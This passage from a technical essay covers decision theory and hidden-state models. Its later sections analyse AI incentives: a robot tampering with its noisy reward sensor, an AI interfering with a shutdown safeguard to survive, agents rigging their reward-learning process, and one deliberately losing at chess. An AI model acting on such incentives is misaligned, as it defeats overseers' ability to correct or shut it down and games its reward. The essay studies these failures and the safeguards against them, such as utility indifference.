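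Their main example is a game between two copies of the same program. If both cooperate, each earns 2 points. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention defects, because that adds one point whatever the copy does. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects an exact copy to do the same, so it cooperates and earns 2 instead of 1. If it instead believes the other player will match its choice with probability q, it expects 2q points from cooperating and 3 − 2q from defecting, so it should cooperate if q is above 3/4.

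This need not conflict with the analysis by Ortega and colleagues. Their imitator goes wrong because it treats its own action as if the expert had chosen it. In a correct model of the imitator, it picks each box with probability 1/2 wherever the prize is. Updating on the pick would then leave its beliefs about the prize's location unchanged, and the delusion would disappear. Meulemans and colleagues similarly proved that an agent whose initial beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about the environment acts like a standard agent, if it plans optimally and no hypothesis rules out any action or observation.

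The remaining question is whether the agent's model of itself is accurate. Meulemans and colleagues proved that their agent's forecasts converge to the truth if its prior gives positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent. Joint AIXI does not meet this condition. The researchers constructed classes of hypotheses that do, but the construction uses idealised machines that no computer could run, and they expect practical approximations to violate the condition.

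An agent can accurately forecast the path it takes and still choose badly. Like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, it may hold a belief that keeps it from ever departing from its usual policy. AIXI with such a prior expects departing to cause disaster, whereas this agent may think departing would only reveal that it lives in a universe with little reward. Meulemans and colleagues proved that some beliefs of this kind can make any deterministic policy look best in any deterministic environment.

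On this account, the agent acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in. In a deterministic universe, the choice was settled from the start, but the agent doesn't know which universe is actual. For each action it considers, it rules out the universes in which it would have chosen differently, and it favours the action for which the remaining universes are best.

### Betting on the past

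If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together settle every choice. The philosopher Arif Ahmed used this to build a problem for causal decision theory. In it, an agent must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

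The agent is sure that determinism is true. If it takes Bet 2, the past caused that choice, so P is true and the agent wins $1. If it takes Bet 1, P is false and it loses $1. The combinations in the other two cells cannot occur.

Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends Bet 1. The agent cannot affect the past, so its choice makes no difference to whether P is true. If P has probability p, the expected payoffs are

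Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever the value of p. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed argues that a theory "stands refuted" if it recommends a sure loss over a sure win.

The argument for Bet 1 resembles the case for randomising in the casino, where habitual play gave a misleading picture of the machines. But the casino inspectors could override a gambler's habit and see what happened, whereas nobody can override the past's influence on the agent's bet. Letting a coin decide would not help, because the past also determined how the coin landed, and P is about whichever bet the agent finally takes. To observe the $10 win, an experimenter would need an agent that takes Bet 1 even though its past caused it to take Bet 2.

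In this case, an evidential agent's choice depends on how confident it is in determinism. Suppose "cause" in P means "settle", and the agent thinks its choice might be irreducibly random, so that no past state would settle it. If determinism is false, P is then false and Bet 2 loses $10. Let d be the agent's confidence in determinism. An evidential agent expects 11d − 10 dollars from Bet 2 and −1 dollar from Bet 1, so it prefers Bet 2 only if d is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. A causal agent prefers Bet 1 whatever the value of d.

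Some causal decision theorists accept the recommendation, including Wolfgang Schwarz in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book. But Schwarz thinks a related case about the laws of nature is a more serious challenge. He also discusses the reply that such cases are not genuine decision problems. Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why a determinist's ordinary choices are still genuine.

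In the case about laws, an agent has good evidence for a set of deterministic laws and can either endorse or deny them, for instance by raising or lowering a hand. Endorsing them seems clearly right. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* explains why this case is difficult for classic causal decision theory, which evaluates each option by what would happen if the agent chose it. On the standard account of such counterfactuals, a different choice in a deterministic world would require either a different past or a violation of the laws. If the laws determine that the agent will not endorse them, endorsing them would make them false and would therefore be a mistake.

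Several philosophers therefore blame the account of counterfactuals and try to keep causal decision theory:

- Cian Dorr argues that the past would have been different if the agent had acted differently. With this change, the theory recommends Bet 2, because P would have been true if the agent had taken it. Ahmed objects that this makes the theory depend on a relation that is not causal.
- Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes an account in which both the laws and the initial conditions would have stayed the same. Schwarz examines the proposal in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* and is not convinced.
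- *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers two ways to keep the laws fixed. One lets the agent reason about impossible worlds, where the laws hold and the agent still does what they rule out. The other changes how the description of the problem refers to the things at stake.

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues that no such repair can deliver everything that causal decision theorists want. Elga considers theories that evaluate an option by supposing that the agent takes it, and applies them to both the bet on the laws and a version of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a smaller prize beside it. A predictor has put a large prize in the box only if it predicted that the agent would decline the smaller one. Causal decision theorists take both because the prediction has already been made. Elga's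 version ties the contents of the box to the same laws as the bet. Elga argues that no theory of this type can recommend both endorsing the well-supported laws in the bet and taking the box and the smaller prize in this version of Newcomb's problem.

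## When the hidden state can be read or changed

Equivalent models lead to the same decisions only if the agent can neither see nor alter the hidden state. A hidden-state model includes a specific variable, such as the coin inside the two-button machine, so an agent using it can calculate what it would gain by seeing the coin or choosing how it lands. An agent using an irreducible-noise model can't calculate this, because its model contains only odds.

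### What reading and setting are worth

An agent that sees the response type before pressing a button loses only in rounds of type "neither", so it achieves the win rate that the planners described earlier wrongly expected. An agent that can set the response type chooses one in which some button wins, presses that button and wins every round.

| Coupling | Win rate after reading | Value of reading | Win rate after setting | Value of setting |
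|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Same | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opposite | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Determinism alone therefore does not make information useful. The best action must also differ between hidden states. At the "same" machine, the coin determines every payout, but an agent that sees the coin can only predict the payouts, not improve them. An agent that can set the state needs only one reachable state that pays, so setting has the same value in every row. At the repaired machine, where B pays three times in four, reading the state helps only in "only A" rounds. Reading is worth between 0 and 0.25, depending on the coupling, while setting is always worth 0.25.

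The agent cannot learn what a window in the case would be worth just by pressing the buttons, however many times it presses them. It could learn this from a trial period in which it sees the coin through the window, provided it knows how the coin determines the payouts, because it would then know what both buttons were going to pay.

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, moves all the randomness of a task into a hidden variable, as Armstrong does, and proves that an agent can identify that variable perfectly while having no influence over anything. An agent can also have a great deal of influence, say over a light switch, and learn nothing about the hidden variable. It can even predict its target perfectly without having learned anything about the target's original state, by overwriting it first. At the machine, an agent that sets the coin can forecast the payout with certainty and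 still not know how the coin had landed before.

*Empowerment* is how much an agent can influence what it will observe, measured in bits. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) pairs it with *plasticity*, which is how much observations can influence the agent. Csaky proves that when both influences pass through one channel of limited capacity, their sum cannot exceed that capacity, so bits used to influence observations are not available for evidence.

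Measured empowerment depends on the choice of world model. With the hidden state held fixed, the two buttons of the "opposite" machine lead to different payouts, so the agent has one bit of empowerment. The two buttons of the "same" machine lead to the same payout, so the agent has zero. If empowerment is calculated from the odds alone, it is zero at both machines, because each button pays half the time. A designer who rewards an agent for empowerment has to decide which of these values to use.

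### How far measurement can improve control

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a limit on what reading can achieve. They measure control by how much it reduces *entropy*, the uncertainty about a system's state. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that certainly shows heads has none. Their Theorem 2 states that

reduction with measurement ≤ best reduction without measurement + I(X; C)

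where I(X; C) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the controller C has about the system's state X. Each bit of measurement buys at most one extra bit of control.

In their example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, a controller that cannot see the state cannot make either one more likely, because flipping leaves the odds even. A controller that has measured the state can always bring it to 0, so one bit of information gives it one bit of control. The "opposite" machine has the same structure, since its payout is the coin's value if the agent presses A and the reverse if it presses B.

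If a controller had an action that sends both states to 0, which corresponds to setting the coin, it would not need to measure the state. The entropy this action removes from the system must reappear in the controller or its surroundings.

In the proof, Touchette and Lloyd add variables to represent the environment, which makes the whole process reversible. They point out that these variables need not have any physical meaning and that nobody gains control by choosing them. The same applies when a modeller rewrites noise as a hidden state. The new variable has a value in the mathematics, but the agent benefits from it only if it has a sensor that responds to something real.

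This upper bound may be far above what the agent can reach. At the "same" machine, one bit of information about the coin gives the agent no control. An agent can also lower entropy without succeeding. If it reads the coin at the "opposite" machine and always presses the losing button, it removes a full bit of uncertainty and earns nothing.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines the "best reduction without measurement" as the best over every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a dial is equally likely to be in any of four positions. One action sends positions 1 and 2 to position 1 and leaves the others alone. The other sends 3 and 4 to position 1, and moves 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. Without measurement, either action removes half a bit of uncertainty. With one bit of measurement, showing which pair the dial is in, the controller can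 send it to position 1 every time, which removes two bits. The correct limit is also two bits, the one bit of measurement plus the one bit that either action can remove when the dial is known to be in the pair that action sends to position 1. Using the half bit from the actual starting distribution instead would give a limit of one and a half bits, which is too low.

One can also use the theorem in reverse. *Proof Explained* describes how a policy that reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could must have information about the initial state. An agent that wins every round at a sealed "opposite" machine, with no way to set the coin, must be getting information about the coin. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to other convex costs.

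Chaotic systems show why determinism is little help to a controller that cannot observe their state. They follow fixed rules, but small uncertainties about the state grow exponentially. If the uncertainty at least doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller must gain at least one bit of information about the state per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

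An agent that explores has to choose what to investigate. A common method rewards it for every prediction error, on the assumption that errors occur where it still has something to learn. This method fails in noisy environments. At the two-button machine, even an agent that knows the exact odds receives one bit of surprise per press, so the reward never runs out. The standard example is a television showing static, which such an agent would watch forever.

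Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, use a hidden-state model to remove the trap. Its hidden state, z, holds everything unpredictable about how an action a takes the environment from state x to state x′. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss. Afterwards they can infer that the die showed one to five, and given that fact the loss follows from the rules. A person who doesn't know the rules cannot make sense of the result even in hindsight. Jarrett and colleagues therefore reward the agent for results that remain puzzling in hindsight:

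bonus = (error in reconstructing x′ from x, a and z) / λ + (information that z carries about x and a)

One network infers z from the whole transition and another reconstructs x′. Training minimizes the bonus, while the agent looks for places where it is still large. Without the second term, z could simply copy x′, which would make every reconstruction perfect and leave the agent with nothing to learn. The term resembles Mesnard and colleagues' rule that hindsight information must not reveal the action. Jarrett and colleagues prove that for a small enough λ the bonus is at least as large as the gap between the learned model and the true environment, and that it falls to zero once the networks have learned everything they can.

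The method modifies BYOL-Explore, a prediction-error method. It was tested in a maze with four markers along the route, with three runs per setting. RND, an alternative, rewards errors in predicting a fixed random function of what the agent sees.

| Noise in the maze | BYOL-Explore | RND | Hindsight method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four markers | All four | All four |
| Blocks that drift at random | Little beyond the first two | Whole maze | Whole maze |
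| Random pixels in a quarter of frames | Worse than with drifting blocks | Worse than with drifting blocks | Whole maze, slightly slower |
| Random pixels whenever the agent does nothing | Trapped at once | Much worse | Whole maze |

In the last setting, BYOL-Explore repeatedly chose the do-nothing action because it switched on the static. The researchers also tried Atari games with "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse, BYOL-Explore on curiosity alone stopped making progress almost immediately, while the hindsight method found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. The hindsight method also improved most of the scores in a set of ten hard exploration games, though with only one run of each.

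None of this depends on the coupling. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not determine the model's answers to counterfactual questions. They don't need those answers, because they use z only to explain the result that actually occurred, and any coupling allows this.

What counts as noise depends on what the agent can already observe. The coin is part of z while it is hidden in a closed case, but once the agent can see it through a window, it is part of x and the agent can learn the payout.

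### When a fixed sequence counts as chance

More computing power, like a better view of the hidden state, can let an agent predict what it previously had to treat as random. The digits of π are fixed by arithmetic, but an agent that has to bet today on a digit far beyond any it can compute should still give each value a probability of about 10 per cent.

*Logical Induction* (2016) makes this precise. A *logical inductor* is a program that sets prices for mathematical statements, as a betting market would, and revises them daily while a slower process proves theorems. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. A sequence of statements is *pseudorandom with frequency p*, relative to the inductor, if no efficient selection rule, including one that uses the market's prices, picks out a group of them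 whose long-run share of truths differs from p.

By Theorem 4.4.2, the price of the nth statement on day n then converges to p. If the digits are hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 per cent and moves to 0 or 1 only when the inductor has had time to determine the digit. If the price stayed too low, a trader could keep buying and would profit on average.

Suppose the "opposite" machine uses distant digits of π as its coin, one for each round, with even digits putting the prize behind A. An idealised predictor such as Solomonoff's would eventually learn the rule and win every round. An agent that cannot compute the digits in time should forecast one half, and no model it can use will beat one that treats the digits as irreducible noise. Reading the hidden state means computing the digits, which gains the agent up to half a point per round. If the effort outweighs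 that gain, the agent does better to treat the digits as luck.

Correct probabilities for individual statements can still miss how the statements depend on one another. *Logical Induction* describes growing blocks of statements, where the parity of a single distant digit settles each block. One half is the right probability for each statement, but millions in a row may turn out true because they depend on the same digit. The theorems also describe behavior in the limit and do not establish how soon the forecasts become good.

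### Which variables an agent has reason to control

To work out whether an agent would want to change a hidden state, one needs to know which variables affect which. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, represent this with a *causal influence diagram*. Its nodes are the agent's decision, the utility that the agent maximises, and the other variables. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent sees that variable before choosing. For a diagram with one decision, they prove three tests:

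- *Value of information.* A variable can be worth observing only if it would still tell the agent something about a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent sees.
- *Value of control.* A variable can be worth setting only if a chain of arrows leads from it to utility, after one deletes the arrows from observations that are no use to the agent.
- *Control incentive.* The agent can have a reason to use its decision to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to utility.

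If a diagram passes one of these tests, some set of numbers for that diagram produces the incentive. The tests give the following results for the coin in the machine.

| Arrows in the diagram | Coin worth reading? | Coin worth setting? | Incentive to influence the coin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin → payout | No | Possibly | No |
| Coin → payout, press → payout | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Coin → payout, press → payout, press → coin | Not defined | Possibly | Possibly |

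The first row is the "same" machine, where the press does nothing. The second row covers the "independent" and "opposite" machines, where "coin" means whatever the case hides. In the third row, the value of information is undefined because the agent cannot see the result of its decision before deciding.

Adding a background noise variable therefore creates no control incentive by itself. The proof compares the agent's ordinary utility with the utility it would get if its decision affected only that variable. Without a chain of arrows from the decision to the coin, the coin has the same value whatever the agent does, so the two utilities are equal. An arrow from the decision to the coin makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. The agent gains nothing if its decision merely causes a second fair toss, since the odds stay the same, but it gains half a point if its decision sets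 the coin.

The coin in the second row has a positive value of control, meaning the agent would benefit from setting it, but the agent has no control incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) separates the two ideas because an incentive should predict behaviour, so it should apply only to variables that the agent can influence within the model. A positive value of control is still a useful warning, because it shows where an arrow missing from the designer's diagram would matter most.

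Data about the agent's behaviour may not reveal that a causal diagram is missing an arrow. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy, but a variable X affects utility in only one of them, so only that one gives the agent a reason to control X. The designer has to know the mechanism to choose between them. The tests also do not measure how strong an incentive is, and they work poorly when causal relationships change over time.

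### A noisy reward sensor

The same analysis applies when the noise is in the agent's reward. Suppose a robot can either clean a room, losing 0.1 points, or leave it dirty. A sensor then reports 1 for clean or 0 for dirty, and the robot receives that number as its reward. The report is right nine times in ten.

Under an irreducible-noise model, cleaning is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and idling is worth 0.1, so the robot cleans. Hidden-state models can explain the sensor's errors in different ways. In a "reversed" model, the sensor reports the opposite of the truth 10 per cent of the time. In a "stuck" model, it reports 1 whatever the truth is 10 per cent of the time, reports 0 whatever the truth is another 10 per cent of the time, and is otherwise right. Both models give the same odds as the irreducible-noise model.

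| What the robot can do | Average reward, reversed | Average reward, stuck | Room left dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither see nor change the sensor's state | 0.80 | 0.80 | Never |
| See it before deciding | 0.91 | 0.82 | 10% of the time (reversed) or 20% (stuck) |
| Set it at no cost | 1.00 | 1.00 | Always |

If no arrow leads from the robot's action to the sensor's state, the robot has no incentive to influence that state. But being able to see the state is enough to cause harm, because the robot stops cleaning whenever it knows that cleaning will not improve the report. If the action can also affect the sensor's state, the robot has a control incentive worth 0.2 points, whichever model is right. As with the two-button machine, the coupling changes the value of reading the state but not the value of setting it.

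A robot that models the noise as irreducible would still have an incentive to alter the sensor. If an action alters the sensor, it changes the odds of a good report, and a robot that happens to try the action can learn this without a hidden-state model. The hidden-state model matters because it can let the robot work out the benefit before trying the action.

Designers can instead change what the reward depends on. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click, which gives it an incentive to change its users' opinions. If the system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences, that incentive disappears, because no chain of arrows to the reward runs through their later opinions.

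### Utility indifference

Some safeguards depend on a random event that the agent cannot affect. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI system that people can destroy if it turns against them. An agent that wants to survive has a reason to interfere with the safeguard. Armstrong's proposal is to route the safeguard through a random event X and adjust the agent's utility u so that it does not care how X turns out:

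- if X = 0, the new utility is u;
- if X = 1, the new utility is u − (average u when X = 1) + (average u when X = 0).

Both averages cover only worlds with the same history up to X. Suppose X = 1 triggers the safeguard, and at some point the agent expects 10 points if X = 0 and 2 if X = 1. The adjustment adds 8 points when X = 1, so the agent expects 10 either way. Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before X do not depend on the probability that X = 1, so it gains nothing by making the safeguard less likely to work.

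A designer has a reason to prefer real chance in this case. Armstrong recommends something like a quantum measurement over a "probabilistic measure of ignorance", because the probability of a quantum event stays constant, whereas an agent might discover a hidden fact early. If the agent learned in advance that X = 0 was impossible, the adjustment would require averaging over worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong's second choice is a coin toss in a chaotic environment. A pseudorandom number would work, by the standard of *Logical Induction*, only as long as the agent could not compute it.

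The agent must also be unable to link X to anything else it cares about. Before X happens, the adjusted agent in effect maximises its average utility *given that X = 0*. Suppose a safe plan is worth 5 points, and a gamble yields 100 points one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. If X is independent of the gamble, the gamble is worth 1 point and the agent chooses the safe plan. If the agent could make X = 0 occur exactly when the gamble wins, it would value the gamble at 100 points, although the gamble would still win only one time in a hundred. Its utility function would then lead it into the same error as the planners that assume success.

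Some side effects remain even when an agent cannot affect an event's probability. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove that if such an agent's reward is constant whenever the event happens, it will behave as if the event were impossible, for example by betting against it at any odds.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also use a hidden-state model to show that a safeguard works. In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. People check the age of 1 per cent of the guests and correct any mistakes, and the robot loses a point for each correction. Giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough earns the robot about 0.50 points per guest. Giving them to everyone earns 0.99, so the robot gives everyone a wristband.

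The remedy is to count drinks only for guests whom people check, adding one for an adult and subtracting one for a minor. The robot does not know which guests will be checked, so it does best to judge every guest's age honestly. To prove that the robot cannot manipulate these events, Armstrong and O'Rourke move the 1 per cent chance of a check into the hidden starting state. Whether a guest is an adult who will be checked is then settled before the robot acts, so no policy can change its probability.

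The robot must not be able to find out in advance whether a guest will be checked. If it knew that a guest would not be checked, no drink served to that guest would affect its reward, and it would have no reason to refuse a minor. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by requiring that the robot always assign a nonzero probability to a check. If the robot's actions could influence who was checked, the starting state alone would no longer determine this, and their proof would fail.

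A random event that the agent can neither foresee nor affect is not enough to keep people in control. *Human Control* (2023) lists further conditions under which utility indifference makes an agent follow an instruction to shut down. The person in charge must stay vigilant and remain able to shut down the agent and any other agents it has created. The agent must treat every instruction as possible, and caution must have no downside for it. It must also still be able to obey when the instruction arrives, however it behaved beforehand, but indifference gives it no reason to preserve that ability.

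## Learning a reward function or choosing it

In the examples so far, someone else chose the agent's goal. An agent can also get its goal while it acts, for instance by asking people. Their answer may reveal a goal that already existed, or it may create the goal. Which of these the agent believes depends on how it models the randomness in the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn a reward function and try to maximise it at the same time. Developers usually separate these two stages. Combining them gives the agent a reason to steer the learning towards whichever goal is easiest to achieve.

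### Asking a parent

In the running example, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The reward function R_B rewards becoming a banker, and R_D rewards becoming a doctor. The child can ask either its mother or its father, and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is easier, so the child will score 10 if it ends up with R_B and 1 if it ends up with R_D.

A *reward-learning process* is a rule that gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function R after a complete history h. The child's rule sets P(R_B | h) to 1 if the parent said "banker" and 0 if the parent said "doctor".

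This definition includes many processes that nobody would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduced the paper, describes an AI that is supposed to find out whether people want cake or death. The AI writes one of the two words on the ground, reads it, and treats it as the answer. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define two conditions that a good learning process should meet.

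The weaker condition relies on the fact that one can average reward functions. For example, 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D gives every history the midpoint of its two scores. Let e(h) be the average of all the reward functions, weighted by P(R | h). A process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the task,

the sum of P(h | history so far, π) × e(h) over all complete histories h

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push the expected result in a direction it prefers. An agent with an unriggable process can still choose how much to learn.

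The stronger condition ties the goal to the world. A process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule P(R | μ) assigns reward functions to environments so that

P(R | h) = the sum of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h) over all environments μ

where P(μ | h) is the agent's belief that it is in environment μ. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about μ, but not μ itself. This is a pure learning process with reward functions in place of numbers, so its average result doesn't depend on the policy. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore also unriggable.

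The child's rule can pass both tests, one or neither, depending on what the child believes about its parents. We write BD for the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", and name the other three worlds the same way.

| Child's belief | Average goal after asking the mother | Average goal after asking the father | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, equally likely | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | Uninfluenceable |
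| All four worlds equally likely | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Certainly BD | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child can assign R_B to BB and R_D to DD, and can find out which of the two worlds it is in by asking either parent.

If the parents answer independently, no such assignment exists. After the mother says "banker", the worlds BB and BD are equally likely and the child is certain of R_B. The average of P(R_B | BB) and P(R_B | BD) must then be 1, so both must be 1. After the father says "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely and the child is certain of R_D, so P(R_B | BD) must be 0, which contradicts the earlier value of 1.

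In the last row, the child picks its goal by picking whom to ask. It asks the mother, because 10 is more than 1. Until it decides whom to ask, R_B has no definite probability. *Reward function learning*, an earlier note, uses this point to define an unriggable process as one whose current probabilities equal the average of the later ones and don't depend on the policy. In a riggable process, one can define the current probabilities to have either property but not both.

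### One noisy parent or two possible worlds

Now suppose the child's model contains a single environment μ, in which whichever parent it asks says "banker" with probability 1/2. This is an irreducible-noise model. With only one environment to believe in, P(μ | h) is always 1, and the formula for an uninfluenceable process reduces to

P(R_B | h) = P(R_B | μ)

The right-hand side is a constant, but the child's rule requires 1 after "banker" and 0 after "doctor", so the process is influenceable. The name is misleading here, since the child cannot affect the answer. The process fails the test because, in this model, nothing in the world corresponds to the right career until a parent speaks.

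If we replace μ with the two deterministic worlds BB and DD, each with probability 1/2, each answer to any question still comes up half the time, so a child that asks one parent sees what it would have seen before. But the learning process is now uninfluenceable, because the parent's answer is now evidence of something the parents had already agreed on.

Whether the process is uninfluenceable depends on how the two answers are coupled, not just on splitting the noise into deterministic worlds. As at the two-button machine, BB and DD each have some probability t, and BD and DB each have 1/2 − t. The process is unriggable for every t, but it is uninfluenceable only if t is 1/2, because any chance of disagreement brings back the contradiction about BD. Armstrong's standard rewriting draws the results of different actions independently, which makes t equal to 1/4 and leaves the process influenceable.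 The child counts as learning a fact only if one hidden fact determines both answers.

A later note, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, uses an imaginary ghost in this role. The ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. Parents who had agreed on an answer beforehand would work equally well.

The difference shows up in the note's example where the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she will say "banker". If the parents answer independently, the father is still equally likely to give either answer. Asking the mother is now worth 10 and asking the father 5.5, so the process has become riggable. If one hidden fact settles both answers, the diary reveals both, and the child gains nothing by choosing one parent over the other. According to the note, a process that stays unriggable whatever true information the agent receives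 must be uninfluenceable.

### Recasting the goal as a fact

Armstrong and colleagues show in Theorem 4 that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, though the set of environments may differ. The set of all deterministic environments always works, and it can reproduce the original forecasts, as in the earlier rewriting. Every complete history keeps the same average reward function e(h), so every policy keeps its value.

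For the child whose parents answer independently, the four original worlds are enough. The theorem's construction assigns them these goals:

| World | Assigned goal | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 14.5 |
| BD or DB | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | −3.5 |

To check this, suppose the mother says "banker". The world is then BB or BD with equal probability, and the average of the two goals is R_B, as it should be. The values also agree, since 14.5 and 5.5 average to 10. If the father says "doctor", the world is BD or DD, the average goal is R_D, and the values 5.5 and −3.5 average to 1.

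The assigned goals are strange. In BB, where both parents recommend banking, the goal is 1.5 times R_B minus a penalty for scoring well as a doctor. The contradiction about BD shows that ordinary probabilities could not work here, so the construction uses weights below 0 and above 1.

The assignment is also not unique. Armstrong and colleagues give an alternative with 2R_B in BB, 2R_D in DD and no reward when the parents disagree. More generally, BD and DB can get any reward function X, and the averages stay the same if BB gets 2R_B − X and DD gets 2R_D − X. Even if X rewarded becoming a plumber, the child would act the same way, because it never learns that its parents disagree. The theorem therefore shows that some assignment of goals to worlds fits the child's behaviour, but it doesn't establish a fact about which career is right.

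Sometimes the recasting needs worlds that cannot exist. Suppose the parents write down their answers, and the child chooses one parent to follow and then sees both answers. The child now learns which of the four worlds it is in, so no assignment of goals to those four can work. The theorem still applies if one adds twelve worlds in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. If all 16 worlds are equally likely, the child sees each pair of answers as often as before. Someone who knows that the parents wrote their answers before the child chose can reject the twelve added worlds, but the child cannot rule them out from its observations alone.

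### An agent that loses at chess on purpose

An agent is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward if white wins. If the coin lands tails, the agent plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may press a button that swaps the two goals without changing which side it plays.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that this process is unriggable. The agent has a 50% chance of ending up wanting white to win, whether or not it presses the button. But it will press the button, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

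Theorem 4 applies here too, and it relabels the manipulation without removing it. Every policy keeps its value, so the recast agent still presses the button and throws the game. One can even recast the process without any strange weights. Assume that pressing the button would also have reversed the coin, which is the "opposite" coupling. There are then two equally likely worlds:

| Goal in this world | Coin and side without the button | Coin and side with the button |
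|---|---|---|
| White wins | Heads, plays white | Tails, plays black |
| Black wins | Tails, plays black | Heads, plays white |

In this model, each world has one fixed goal, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. The button changes which side the agent plays, and the agent pursues its goal by losing. The coin lands heads half the time with or without the button, so the agent's records fit this model as well as the ordinary one.

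The behaviour is manipulation because the button doesn't affect the coin. Heads therefore means "white wins" if the agent leaves the button alone and "black wins" if the agent presses it, so no fixed goal fits both cases. As with the parents' written answers, an observer needs to know the mechanism to see the problem.

### Giving up reward under every goal

Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour. In a variant of the earlier example, the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" loses one point for asking the mother, whichever goal the child ends up with.

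| Action | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Goal the child ends up with | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

The child asks the mother, even though asking the father is better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They prove that an agent maximising the value of an unriggable process never does this.

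Without the one-point penalty, the child's process is just as riggable, but the child sacrifices nothing. By Theorem 7, a process is riggable exactly when one can relabel its reward functions so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves averages.

The proof starts from two actions, a and b, that lead to different average goals. It relabels the goals so that a's average goal scores 1 after action a, b's average goal scores −1 after action a, and every goal scores one point more after b than after a. The agent then gets 1 from a and −1 + 1 = 0 from b, so it chooses a, even though b is a point better under every goal.

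An earlier note, *why we want unbiased learning processes*, gave the same warning. A reader asked whether the agent could act on its current estimate of the reward function. The reply was that the estimate depends on the agent's actions.

### Following the answer to a question nobody asked

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual fix and illustrate it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own goal. The fix is to tell it to maximise the reward function that the envelope *would* have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but what it writes is not evidence of what somebody else would have written.

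In general, the designer picks a default policy π, and each environment receives the goals that the original process would have produced under π:

P(R | μ) = the sum of P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h) over all complete histories h

This is uninfluenceable by construction because it depends only on μ. If the default is to ask the mother, and the child knows she would say "banker", its goal is R_B whatever it does. The designer now makes the choice the child used to make, since the goal would be R_D if the default were to ask the father.

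Whether the repair works depends on how the agent models randomness. If the child's model is the single noisy environment, the formula gives R_B a probability of 1/2, and the mother's answer cannot change that probability. Even if the child follows the default policy and hears the mother say "doctor", it learns nothing about its goal. To learn from the answer, it needs a model in which some hidden fact determined what the mother would say.

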